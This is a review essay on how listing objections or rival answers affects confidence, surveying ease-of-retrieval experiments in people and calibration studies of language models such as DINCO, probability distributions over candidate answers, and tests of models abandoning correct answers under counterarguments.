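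*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) describes a newer test. In the first of two experiments, 241 students who supported drug testing for welfare recipients read the same three arguments against it. The researchers presented these to some students as the strongest reasons against testing and to others as the weakest. The students wrote down their thoughts and received a made-up score of nine out of ten. The researchers told some students that the score measured how well they had refuted the message, and told others that it measured how well they had supported their own opinion.

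Students who believed they had refuted strong arguments rated their certainty at 7.0 on a nine-point scale, against 6.12 for those who believed they had refuted weak ones. Among students who believed they had supported their own opinion, the supposed strength of the message made no significant difference (6.53 for strong and 6.66 for weak). A second experiment, with 287 people and another topic, produced a similar pattern. Refuting supposedly weak arguments seems to have lowered certainty about as much as refuting supposedly strong ones raised it, although every group received feedback, so there was no baseline. The students had all read the same arguments, so the differences in certainty came from what they believed about those arguments and their own responses.

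Rucker and Petty (2004) studied failed counterarguing, in which people look for faults in a persuasive message, find none that convince them, and change their minds. These people can end up more certain of their new opinion than people whose opinions changed just as much without any attempt to resist. Their failed search can make them feel that they have checked the message properly.

Something similar could happen when people argue against their own answers. If they think of an objection that seems serious and then dismiss it, the answer may seem to have passed a test. Listing one objection that comes easily to mind should therefore lower confidence if confidence depends on ease of retrieval, but could raise it if confidence depends on surviving attacks. The increase would require the person to take the objection seriously and believe they have answered it. The persuasion experiments don't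 measure calibration either, because they asked people how certain they were of opinions, such as support for drug testing, with no correct answer available for comparison.

### Attempts to replicate the effect

Most research on ease of retrieval concerns judgments other than hindsight. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2018) combined 582 effect sizes from 263 studies in which people listed a few or many examples of something and then made a judgment. The average effect was medium-sized, but up to a third of it could be due to publication bias, which means that studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than those that don't.

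The felt difficulty explained only about a third to a half of the effect, so something else must also contribute. Weingarten and Hutchinson discuss the possibility that people who search for many examples also think of more examples that point the other way. Someone trying to find ten objections to an answer might keep thinking of reasons it is right. Any rise in confidence would then be partly due to new evidence, and would be easier to defend than a rise caused by the feeling of difficulty. Another possibility is that people guess what the researchers expect when they are asked how hard the task was just before making their judgment.

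Two large studies have failed to reproduce the 1991 result. *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics* (Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues, 2019) tested seven well-known psychological effects on representative samples of American adults. Six appeared, although usually more weakly than in earlier studies of students. The seventh, the ease-of-retrieval pattern from the assertiveness experiments, did not appear in a sample of more than 1,300 people. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer, 2021) repeated the assertiveness experiment with 661 people and also found no effect.

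Groncki and colleagues also ran three studies that come closer to measuring confidence in an answer. Participants acted as eyewitnesses and made an identification, then said how confident they were in it. The researchers varied how many reasons participants had to give to justify the identification in one study (343 people), and how many instances of a weak or strong memory they had to give in the other two (350 and 312 people). The number required had no effect on confidence in any study. The first study tests whether struggling to find support lowers confidence, which is not a direct test of whether struggling to find objections raises it.

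*Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026) reports the closest test with objections. In its first experiment, 128 people saw six news headlines, half of them real, that earlier raters had found neither clearly believable nor clearly unbelievable. For each headline, they gave either two or six reasons why it was true or why it was false, then rated its credibility from 1 to 9. Giving six reasons felt harder than giving two, but the number of reasons had no reliable effect on credibility. Only the side people argued made a difference, with ratings averaging 4.92 after reasons why a headline was true and 3.65 after reasons why it was false.

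Listing six objections to a headline therefore affected participants' ratings of it about as much as listing two, and there was no sign that the longer list backfired. This result calls for caution because even two objections felt hard to produce, with a median difficulty of 6.83 out of 9, compared with 8.00 for six. The researchers also acknowledge that participants may have matched their ratings to the side they had just argued. In a second experiment, 135 people gave only reasons why the headlines were true, some of them with just 20 seconds per reason. The number of reasons again made no difference. Combining the comparable groups from both experiments gave a difference of 0.08 standard deviations, but the sample was only large enough to reliably detect effects of about half a standard deviation or larger.

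The two sides disagree about whether these failures count against the theory. Schwarz mainly argues that the number of examples matters only because it makes recall feel easy or difficult. People's judgments depend on that feeling and how they interpret it, and the number that feels difficult varies with the topic and how much they know. In his early work, when a task was too obviously difficult, people blamed the task and drew no conclusion about themselves. He would therefore expect some studies to find no effect.

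This explains a failure when the longer list does not feel harder, but in most of the recent studies it did. Groncki and colleagues changed how difficult the task felt in three of their four studies, as did both headline experiments. In *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm (2025) had 392 people in two experiments recall few or many of the pleasant or unpleasant items they had seen paired with something neutral, such as a brand logo. Recalling more felt harder, but it didn't change how much they liked what they were rating. People who found recall easier showed stronger effects of the pairings, but this could be because they remembered the pairings better. Schwarz could still argue that participants in all these studies blamed the task for the difficulty. To test that, researchers would have to record what participants thought caused the difficulty.

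Schimmack thinks there may be no effect to explain. In Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?*, he points out that Weingarten and Hutchinson's correction for publication bias gave tiny studies as much weight as large ones. Seven of their data points came from fewer than ten people each, six of them from a single dissertation on children. When he weighted studies by size and corrected for bias, the average correlation fell to 0.006, with a margin of error of about 0.05. Of the 128 published tests he collected, 83% were statistically significant. He estimates that only about 8% would have been if researchers had published every test they ran.

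His estimate also has weaknesses. A few large samples strongly influence it, as he acknowledges, and his correction can underestimate a real effect. He also found a few exceptions that might be real. In one set of experiments, people who recalled many facts about an event such as New Year's Eve rated their memory of it as worse than people who recalled only a few. Confidence in a trivia answer is partly a judgment about one's own memory, so ease of retrieval could affect it more than it affects ratings of personality. However, an eyewitness's confidence also depends on memory, and Groncki and colleagues found no effect on it.

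People clearly tend to find long lists harder to write, but there is little good evidence that this feeling makes them more confident in their answers. Most of the support comes from hindsight experiments that may not be reliable and from small studies of other judgments. The studies closest to measuring confidence in an answer found no effect. Whether language models respond similarly to long lists is a separate question.

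### When a failed search should raise confidence

A model can reasonably become more confident after failing to find objections to its answer. If the answer is wrong, a careful search will often turn up a good reason to doubt it, so finding none is some evidence that the answer is right. The strength of this evidence depends on how often such a search finds objections to wrong answers and how often it finds them to right ones.

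Suppose someone has given 100 answers at 70% confidence and is well calibrated, so 70 are right and 30 are wrong. They then search for objections and find a strong one for 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, since correct answers can also have plausible objections. That leaves 56 right answers and 12 wrong ones without a strong objection, so confidence in those 68 should rise to 56/68, or 82%. Only 14 of the other 32 answers are right, so confidence in them should fall to 44%.

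Let p be the confidence before the search, w the probability of finding a strong objection if the answer is wrong, and r the probability of finding one if it is right. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence after the search is p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − w)] if it finds no strong objection, and pr / [pr + (1 − p)w] if it finds one. The table applies these formulas to four kinds of search, each starting at 70% confidence.

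| Kind of search | Chance of an objection if the answer is wrong | Chance if it is right | Confidence after finding none | Confidence after finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.60 | 0.20 | 82% | 44% |
| Very thorough | 0.95 | 0.20 | 97% | 33% |
| By someone who knows little about the subject | 0.06 | 0.02 | 71% | 44% |
| Finds objections equally often either way | 0.40 | 0.40 | 70% | 70% |

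Someone who knows little about a subject will rarely find an objection even to a wrong answer, so a failed search should hardly change their confidence. The people in Sanna and Schwarz's 2003 study who blamed the difficulty on their own ignorance were therefore right not to treat it as evidence about the event. If someone who knows little does find an objection, it should count as much as in the first row, because wrong answers are still three times as likely as right ones to produce it.

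The last row describes someone who can produce a plausible objection to anything. Whether they find an objection doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so it shouldn't change their confidence.

Searching for objections should not change a well-calibrated person's average confidence. In the first example, 68 answers at 82% and 32 answers at 44% still average 70%. If such a person becomes more confident about nearly every answer after searching, they must be giving too much weight to their failure to find objections.

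An overconfident person who responds correctly to the search remains almost as overconfident on average. Suppose they start at 90% on the same 100 answers, of which 70 are right. By the same formulas, their confidence should rise to 95% when the search finds nothing and fall to 75% when it finds an objection. Their average confidence falls only from 90% to 88%, which is still 18 points too high. Their Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.22, mostly because the search singles out answers that are more likely to be wrong. Objections can be useful even if they barely reduce average overconfidence, and a large drop in average confidence suggests that something besides the objections is lowering it.

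A change in confidence is a distortion when it is larger than these probabilities justify. The experiments on the Gurkha war can be used to check for this, if their data are sound. Some students read that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had won, and their estimates didn't depend on which outcome they had read about. Whatever the facts of the war, the two sides' chances of winning beforehand could not have added up to more than 100%. In the second experiment, the rough total for the two sides (double the average estimate) was 97% for students who did not know the outcome, 116% for those who knew it and listed nothing, and 136% for those who had to list ten alternatives.

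Asking for a fixed number of objections can cause this kind of mistake, because the difficulty comes from the number requested. Someone who is asked for ten objections and finds seven still has seven reasons for doubt, and falling short means very little because it would happen with almost any answer. If people could find ten objections to 2% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones, falling short should raise confidence from 70% to only 70.2%. But someone who treated each of the three missing objections as a separate failed search, with the probabilities from the first example, would go from 70% to 95%. The three failures aren't independent, because they come from the same search of the same memory. Asking people for every objection they can find, as Koriat and colleagues did with their four-box table, at least avoids setting a target.

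## Ways to have a model weigh objections before it states its confidence

A language model can write a plausible objection to almost any answer. Objections therefore help identify wrong answers only if the objections, or the confidence the model states after them, differ between right and wrong answers. Researchers have tried four main procedures, which need different numbers of calls to the model.

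| Procedure | Steps | Calls to the model per question |
|---|---|---|
| List reasons | Answer, list reasons the answer may be wrong, state a confidence | One, or two if a new session does the review |
| List rival answers | Name several possible answers and give each a probability | One |
| Argue for each answer | Write a case for every candidate, challenge and defend each case, compare them | About three per candidate, plus one for the verdict |
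| Judge rivals separately | Generate rival answers, ask for confidence in each in its own session, rescale | At least one per rival |

### Listing reasons, then giving a number

An early form of this procedure asked for evidence in general, without mentioning objections. In *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 list relevant facts and their sources, reason about them, and then answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.303 to 0.228. The model also remarked on missing evidence or conditions in 8.8% of its answers, compared with 3.9% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The calibration results use token probabilities and P(True), not stated confidence, which the researchers dropped after it did worst in their first comparison.

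Many newer models reason at length by default before answering, and this can make them more confident. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that models became more confident when they reasoned first, and that the increase was larger when the answer was wrong. Koriat and colleagues found that people think of supporting reasons without being asked, and a model's ordinary reasoning may do something similar. Asking a model for reasons against its answer is therefore different from asking it to think more.

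Few studies have made that request and then measured stated confidence. Two that have are the bug-hunting experiment by Kaddour and colleagues and *Reasoning about Uncertainty* by Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025). In the second, a reasoning model answered a question and stated its confidence, and the researchers gave its reasoning to a new session of the same model. In one version, they asked the new session only to reassess the confidence. In another, they asked it to look for flaws in the reasoning first. In a stricter form of that version, they also hid the original confidence figure. They never asked the new session for a new answer, so any change in ECE came from the confidence figures.

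Across o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a neutral review with no instruction to criticise increased confidence and slightly raised average expected calibration error (ECE). Asking for flaws lowered average ECE on all three sets of questions, especially on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, so the benefit seems to come from the criticism rather than the second look. Hiding the original confidence figure made the reviews more cautious, which slightly worsened calibration on one easier set.

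The models behind these averages responded differently. The reviews improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but they made Claude more overconfident, and the share of its estimates between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. Claude had been the best calibrated of the three. It may have found few flaws and treated that as confirmation, but the study did not test this. The study also didn't measure discrimination, so the other two models may simply have become less confident about everything, as GPT-5.2-Codex did when it looked for bugs.

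Zong and colleagues' self-critique prompt did worse. The model had to look for ambiguities and gaps in its reasoning, and could change its answer as well as its confidence. On questions that require several factual steps, ECE for stated confidence rose from 0.226 to 0.238 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.261 to 0.278 in a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1.

The same researchers had more success with training. They had GPT-4o compare a model's reasoning with a reference solution and write a critique of the model's confidence, then trained the model on critiques for 2,000 questions. ECE on the multi-step questions fell to 0.179 for Qwen and 0.176 for the reasoning model. On simple factual questions, Qwen's ECE barely changed. GPT-4o's critiques were useful even where GPT-4o was poorly calibrated. On a set of hard mathematics problems, its own ECE was 0.526, yet training on its critiques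 lowered the reasoning model's ECE from 0.480 to 0.432. GPT-4o had the reference solution when it wrote those critiques, but a model reviewing its own answer doesn't have one.

The largest comparison of prompts concerns forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 added instructions with a plain request for a probability. Four models answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events after their training data ended. The table shows the instructions closest to a counterargument step, along with a simple warning about overconfidence. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

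| Added instruction | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.4 points |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 | 15.2 points |
| Premortem (imagine each outcome and explain it) | −0.008 | 15.4 points |
| Self-critique | −0.004 | 16.5 points |
| Counterfactual reasoning | −0.004 | 16.2 points |
| Simulated debate | −0.003 | 13.9 points |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 points |
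| Propose, evaluate, select | +0.033 | 17.5 points |

Only the last of these changes was statistically significant in the main analysis, and it made the Brier score worse. In a simpler analysis, pros and cons and the premortem appeared to help, but those results were not significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested. The margin of error for each change was about 0.011, so listing pros and cons could improve the score by as much as 0.02 or do nothing. In a second study, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, a long prompt combining the most promising instructions from research on people improved the score by 0.009, but this was not significant either.

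None of these instructions moved forecasts towards 50% on average, and most moved them further away. The models were already cautious, so they had little overconfidence for objections to correct. Their average Brier scores of 0.21 to 0.23 were only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by stating 50% every time. They also didn't choose an initial answer to argue against, so the experiment doesn't show how objections would affect a model that had already given an answer at 95%.

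### Spreading probability over several answers

A model can also consider rival answers without listing reasons. In 2023, Tian and colleagues introduced a prompt that asks for several guesses and a probability for each, an idea inspired by the experiments of Lord and colleagues and of Mussweiler and colleagues. Asked about Wellington, a model might give 1865 a probability of 70% and 1862 one of 40%. The prompt makes the model name the strongest rival, but these probabilities are impossible because they add up to 110%.

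Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, added a requirement that the probabilities sum to 100%. The model reasons, lists every answer it thinks possible, and divides the probability among them. When the question has no fixed options, it also assigns a probability to "None of the above". For example, if it gives 60% to 1865, 30% to 1862 and 10% to anything else, its confidence in the final answer is 60%. This takes one call, although the response is longer. The table compares the ECE of this method with those of a single confidence figure and of two guesses with unconstrained probabilities.

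| Model and type of question | Single figure | Two guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1, open-ended | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V3, multiple choice | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.143 |
| DeepSeek-V3, open-ended | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-4B, open-ended | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |

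Accuracy hardly changed, but discrimination improved, which a general fall in confidence could not achieve. GPT-4.1's AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.760 on the multiple-choice questions and from 0.679 to 0.718 on the open-ended ones. These are unusually good results for a prompt. The advantage shrank but remained after Wang and colleagues trained models with rewards for good calibration.

Both added requirements matter. Without "None of the above", Qwen3-4B's ECE on open-ended questions rose from 0.331 to 0.501, because the model had to divide all the probability among the few answers it could think of. Without the rule that probabilities sum to 100%, GPT-4.1's ECE on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.136 to 0.223. When the researchers rescaled those probabilities to sum to 100% afterwards, ECE fell to 0.109. But on open-ended questions, rescaling gave GPT-4.1 an AUROC of only 0.674, compared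 with 0.718 when the model made the probabilities sum to 100% itself.

Other tests of candidate lists are less encouraging. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested three 2024 models on science questions at high school, college and expert level. Asking for several guesses lowered average ECE across nine sets of questions from 0.27 to 0.17 for Llama 3 and from 0.33 to 0.16 for Claude 3 Sonnet, but only from 0.23 to 0.22 for GPT-4o. It made calibration worse for all three models on high school and college biology, where they were already well calibrated. The reasoning models that Mei and colleagues tested did about as well when simply asked for an answer and a confidence as when asked for five guesses.

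Xu and colleagues had better results when the models gave no answers. They showed each model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly. ECE fell to between 0.13 and 0.14 for all three models, although this method also worsened calibration on most of the easy biology sets. The researchers suggest that working out an answer interferes with judging whether it will be correct. However, a single estimate for ten questions doesn't show which ones the model is likely to get wrong.

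### Arguing for each answer in turn

Sieck and colleagues found that students were least overconfident when they assumed each answer was true and explained why. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a similar procedure with GPT-3.5 in *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs*. For each candidate answer, they told the model that the answer was correct and had it explain why. The same model then attacked the explanation as a critic and defended it against the attack. Finally, it read every exchange as a judge and picked an answer. For a question with five options, one round of debate takes at least 16 calls.

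On 300 five-option commonsense questions, the debate procedure got 79.3% right, compared with 74.7% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 77.3% for a majority vote among several attempts. The debate beat the majority vote by only six questions. When the judge saw the explanations without the attacks and defences, accuracy fell to 75.0%. GPT-3.5 could also justify wrong answers, so the five explanations alone seem to have helped the judge little. Attacking them was more informative because the model abandoned its assigned answer more often when that answer was wrong.

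Fang and colleagues measured accuracy but did not ask for confidence. Schoenegger and colleagues tested a simulated debate, which takes much less computation than a full one because the model writes the whole debate in a single response. It made no clear difference to the quality of forecasts. It remains uncertain whether a full debate would improve stated confidence enough to justify the computation. A simpler alternative is to have the model consider each candidate answer separately but ask it only for a probability.

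### Judging rival answers in separate sessions

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, describe a problem they call suggestibility, in which a model gives a claim more credence because the claim appears in its input. For example, a model that has no information about Kang Ji-hwan might assign 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate session, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. The researchers hypothesize that much overconfidence arises this way, and that models are more suggestible when they have less relevant information.

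The researchers tested this on 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. Qwen3-8B produced ten candidate answers per question and judged each one separately. The researchers then added up its P(True) for the candidates, adjusting for duplicates. The total can range from 0 to 10, but should not exceed 1 if the candidates are incompatible. If the model recognised when it didn't know, the total would be lower on questions it had answered wrongly. If its errors were mostly misconceptions it was sure of, the total would be similar for right and wrong answers. If it was suggestible, the total would be higher on the questions it got wrong. The results matched this last prediction, with both a higher mean and a higher median on those questions.

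The pattern had many exceptions. Some wrongly answered questions had totals near zero, and many correctly answered ones had totals above 1. The researchers point out that a model can guess correctly while uncertain, so correctness is only a rough measure of how much the model knows. They found the same trend on SimpleQA and in biographies.

Their method, distractor-normalised coherence (DINCO), uses the total to correct the confidence. It assumes that suggestibility multiplies the confidence in every answer to a question by about the same factor. If the underlying probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, the inflated ones add up to that factor, so dividing by their total removes the inflation. Let c be the confidence in the model's answer and rᵢ the confidence in rival i. The corrected confidence is

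c / max(1, c + Σ rᵢuᵢvᵢ),

where uᵢ and vᵢ are weights between 0 and 1 that prevent some rivals from counting fully. With two incompatible birth years at 0.6 each, and both weights equal to 1, the total is 1.2 and each year ends up at 0.5. Sieck and colleagues used the same division on students' probabilities, but without the minimum of 1.

Because of that minimum, the correction can lower confidence but never raise it. If 1980 had 0.6 and 1990 only 0.1, dividing by their total of 0.7 would raise confidence in 1980 to 0.86. But a low total may only mean that the list is missing an answer the model would rate as plausible, so DINCO leaves the figure at 0.6.

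The weights come from a small language model trained to judge whether one statement implies or contradicts another. The weight uᵢ, which keeps duplicates from being overcounted, is 1 divided by the sum of the probabilities that each claim in the list implies rival i. If two rivals mean the same thing, each counts half. The weight vᵢ is the probability that rival i contradicts the original answer, averaged over both orders of comparison.

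Suppose a model says someone was born in 1980, the rival answers are "1990", "the year 1990" and "the early 1980s", and all four answers score 0.6. Without weights, the total is 2.4, and dividing 0.6 by it gives a confidence of 0.25. With weights, the first two rivals count as one and the third is left out, because someone born in 1980 was born in the early 1980s. The total is then 1.2 and the confidence is 0.5. In tests with Qwen3-8B, removing the weights raised the ECE of the normalised confidence from 0.171 to 0.358.

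#### Why the sessions are separate

If a prompt lists 1980 and 1990 together, the model can give them 50% each so that they add up to 100%. The figures then look coherent even if the model would have accepted either year on its own. Separate sessions reveal this inconsistency. They also stop a rival answer from affecting confidence in the others, since a model may give the rival more credence merely because it appears in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues had already found that two methods that generate several attempts or opinions before settling on an answer raised GPT-3's ECE from 0.303 to 0.347 and 0.330. Each separate session still contains a claim, so suggestibility remains, but it applies to every claim in the same way and division can correct for it.

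The correction fails if suggestibility affects some answers more than others. The wording of the prompt could cause this, for example by presenting one answer as the model's own and another as the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared these two wordings. DINCO's prompts avoid this difference by calling each short answer a "candidate answer". The correction also does little about misconceptions. If a model gives 0.95 confidence to a wrong year and almost none to any other, the total stays near 1, so the correction hardly changes the model's confidence.

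#### What DINCO gained

The full method averages the normalised confidence with self-consistency, which is the share of repeated attempts at the question that agree with the answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin combined the two measures because the answer a model generates most readily is often not the one it rates most highly. The two answers matched on only 592 of their 1,000 test questions. The table gives the ECE for each method. The figures for separate rivals use the normalised confidence alone.

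| Model and questions | P(True) for one answer | Ten guesses in one prompt | Token probability of the answer | Separate rivals | Full DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 | 0.341 | 0.149 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.387 | 0.538 | 0.104 | 0.084 | 0.177 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 0.189 | 0.146 | 0.243 | 0.168 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.300 | 0.254 | 0.252 | 0.218 | 0.121 |
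| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 | 0.338 | 0.263 | 0.164 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.409 | 0.535 | 0.098 | 0.105 | 0.088 |

The best existing method on average was the probability the model assigned to the text of its own answer. DINCO's ECE was lower than this baseline's by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on SimpleQA. These averages depend heavily on which models are included. Almost all of the SimpleQA gain comes from GPT-4.1, and for Qwen3-1.7B the full method did worse than the baseline. The part of DINCO closest to a counterargument step is judging rival answers separately, and that part alone beat P(True) for a single answer with all six models.

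Full DINCO also improved discrimination. For Qwen3-8B, AUROC was 0.817 with P(True), 0.853 with separate rivals and 0.879 with full DINCO. For biographies, DINCO splits the text into single claims and generates false alternatives to each. Qwen3-8B's ECE on biographies fell from 0.433 to 0.076.

These results require access to token probabilities. The researchers also tested a version for models that return only text, which is the cleanest test of separate sessions. GPT-4.1 and Gemini each named ten candidates and gave their probabilities in one prompt. The researchers then discarded those probabilities and asked about each candidate separately. Asking separately and normalising the results lowered ECE from 0.338 to 0.213 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.535 to 0.208 for Gemini. AUROC hardly changed, from 0.632 to 0.607 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.566 to 0.595 for Gemini. Separate sessions therefore improved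 the level of confidence but barely helped to identify the wrong answers. Repeating the question and counting how often the same answer came back gave an AUROC of about 0.75 for both models.

In the main tests, DINCO used five rivals and five repeated attempts. Because the model also has to judge each rival, this took 32% more computation than ten repeated attempts. Confidence based on 100 repeated attempts was still less well calibrated than DINCO's, even though it took 7.6 times as much computation.

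Asking for ten guesses in one prompt gave poor results, while Wang and colleagues got good results from a single prompt, but the two prompts were quite different. Wang and colleagues had the model reason first and make its probabilities add up to 100%. The ten-guess prompt allowed only guesses and numbers, with no explanation and no rule about their sum. Neither study tested the other's method, so it is unclear whether separate sessions would still help a model that had already reasoned its way to a full distribution.

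### Limits of prompting

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the prompting strategies it tested consistently improved calibration. The researchers asked eight open-weight models questions about medical scans, such as which organ an image shows. All eight were overconfident, and larger models were not reliably better. The study compared more than eight ways of obtaining a confidence, including step-by-step reasoning, warnings of a penalty for mistakes, questioning in several stages, and requests for several guesses. Requests for several guesses were a partial exception, but the improvement was small, lowering the mid-sized models' average ECE on open-ended questions from 0.419 to 0.356.

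Platt scaling, a standard correction applied afterwards, did far better, lowering the same ECE of 0.419 to 0.042. It uses questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts a model's confidence into the accuracy usually found at that level. Most of the prompts in this study did not ask for counterarguments, so it provides little direct evidence about prompts that do. Platt scaling is still a strong baseline for those prompts, because anyone with a few hundred marked answers can fit such a curve without extra calls to the model.

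Platt scaling can't improve discrimination, because it keeps answers in the same order of confidence. Byun and colleagues raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 points by adding a measure of whether the model's answer depended on the image. A counterargument step could also improve discrimination if its objections contained information that the original confidence lacked. AUROC also rose with full distributions and with DINCO, which suggests that considering rival answers sometimes provides such information.

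Some prompts challenge the model's answer without giving an objection. *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025) includes a method for models that interpret images, in which the user says "I don't think your answer is right" before asking for a confidence. This is meant to reduce overconfidence, but the sentence gives no reason for doubt and is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so any fall in confidence would be a response to being challenged.

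Research on the inner workings of models may explain why prompts often achieve little. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated stated confidence to a small set of components in each model it studied. These components respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. Adjusting the ten most influential ones greatly improved calibration. If other models produce their confidence figures in a similar way, a good objection in the text may have little effect on the number that follows it.

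Training can change how a model produces its confidence figure. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. They rewarded the first for matching the model's success rate over repeated attempts at the question, and the second for matching whether that answer was right. On one set of mathematics problems, this gave a 7-billion-parameter model an ECE 52.5% lower than the best method that trained only one figure. Only people who can change the model can use this training, but anyone can add a counterargument step to a prompt.

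## How many objections to ask a model for

Anyone who adds a counterargument step to a prompt must decide how many objections to request. People find long lists harder to write than short ones, and some psychologists think people treat that difficulty as evidence. In *The role of ease of retrieval and attribution in memory judgments* (Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli, 1998), people who recalled 12 childhood events were more likely than those who recalled four to conclude that they had forgotten large parts of their childhood.

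A language model can write ten objections as fluently as two, so it may get no sign of difficulty from writing a long list. The difficulty would have to appear in the text, for example as visibly weak later objections or a statement that the model could find no more. The number of objections could also affect confidence in other ways. A longer list may contain more real evidence, but it also adds more claims to the model's input, and a suggestible model gives those claims some credence whether or not they are true.

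No published study seems to have asked models for different numbers of objections and then measured their confidence. In the closest large experiment, reported in *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) varied the length of a single argument and recorded whether models changed their answers.

### Arguments of one to ten sentences

The experiment used 2,052 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In the first stage, a model received a question and one of the wrong options, and had to defend that option in exactly 1, 3, 5 or 10 sentences while arguing against all the others. The prompt banned hedging, but the model could decline by returning a fixed marker.

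In the second stage, the same model answered the question in a new session. If it answered correctly, the next message presented the argument as reasoning for another choice and asked for the correct answer given this reasoning. Nobody told the model that it was wrong or that anyone disagreed, so the design largely separates the effect of an argument from that of social pressure. However, the wording still suggests that the answer should change, and the study had no condition in which models answered again without an argument.

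The table gives each model's cave rate, the share of its initially correct answers that it abandoned. In the last column, the message also stated that the model itself had produced the argument in an earlier session.

| Model | 1 sentence | 3 sentences | 5 sentences | 10 sentences | Average | Average when told the argument was its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 97.5% | 97.7% | 96.8% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
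| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.6% | 69.6% | 76.3% | 79.3% | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 61.4% | 61.6% | 62.1% | 71.9% | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 36.3% | 36.0% | 39.2% | 45.8% | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.1% | 24.0% | 23.3% | 21.3% | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.4% | 24.3% | 23.8% | 20.7% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 19.1% | 18.2% | 17.1% | 15.7% | 17.5% | 20.3% |
| All seven | 48.4% | 47.3% | 48.5% | 50.2% | 48.7% | 55.7% |

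Length made almost no difference on average. Models caved 48.4% of the time with one sentence and 50.2% with ten. But the two smaller Qwen models caved about ten percentage points more often with ten sentences than with one, and most of that increase came between five sentences and ten. Kim and Khashabi had earlier found that more detailed rebuttals made models more likely to cave, which fits these two models but not the others.

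The three most stable models caved slightly less often as the arguments got longer. Nikeghbal and colleagues call these drops not significant because the margins of error for one-sentence and ten-sentence arguments overlap, but that test is stricter than necessary. GPT-5.1's rate fell by 3.8 points, and the margin of error on that difference is about 2.8 points even if the two rates are treated as independent, so the drop may well be real. Perhaps a longer argument for a wrong answer contains more claims that a capable model can identify as false.

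This drop looks a little like the human finding that long lists backfire, but it can't have the same cause. The models received a finished argument in a new session, so any difficulty in writing it could affect them only through the argument itself. A longer argument also doesn't necessarily contain more objections, since ten sentences can develop just one. To separate the effects of length and number, researchers would have to compare one objection in ten sentences with five objections in ten sentences.

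### Differences between models and subjects

Cave rates depended far more on the model than on the length of the argument. Average rates ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5 35B to 97.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, while no model's rate varied by more than about 10 percentage points across lengths. Larger Qwen models caved less often, but Llama 3.3 70B caved almost twice as often as the much smaller Qwen3.5 9B.

The cave rate also varied by subject. Averaged over all models and conditions, it was 20.9% in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in moral disputes. Nine of the ten most stable subjects were in science, technology or mathematics, where a model can often check an answer by working it out again. Law, virology and security studies were among the least stable. A counterargument step that is safe for arithmetic may therefore make a model abandon many right answers to legal questions.

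Models were also more likely to abandon an answer if they had hedged more when first giving it. Some of the correct answers they abandoned were probably close to guesses, and it is reasonable to abandon a guess when there is a good argument for another option. The arguments that models resisted contained more confident words, such as "clearly" and "certainly", than the arguments that changed their answers.

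Telling a model that the argument was its own raised the cave rate by seven points on average, and by 19 points for Qwen3.5 4B. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that models defer to their own earlier output. But the models were told that they had produced the argument when asked the same question, and weren't told that they had been instructed to defend a wrong option. A model that believed this would have a fair reason for doubt, because one of its own attempts would seem to have reached a different answer.

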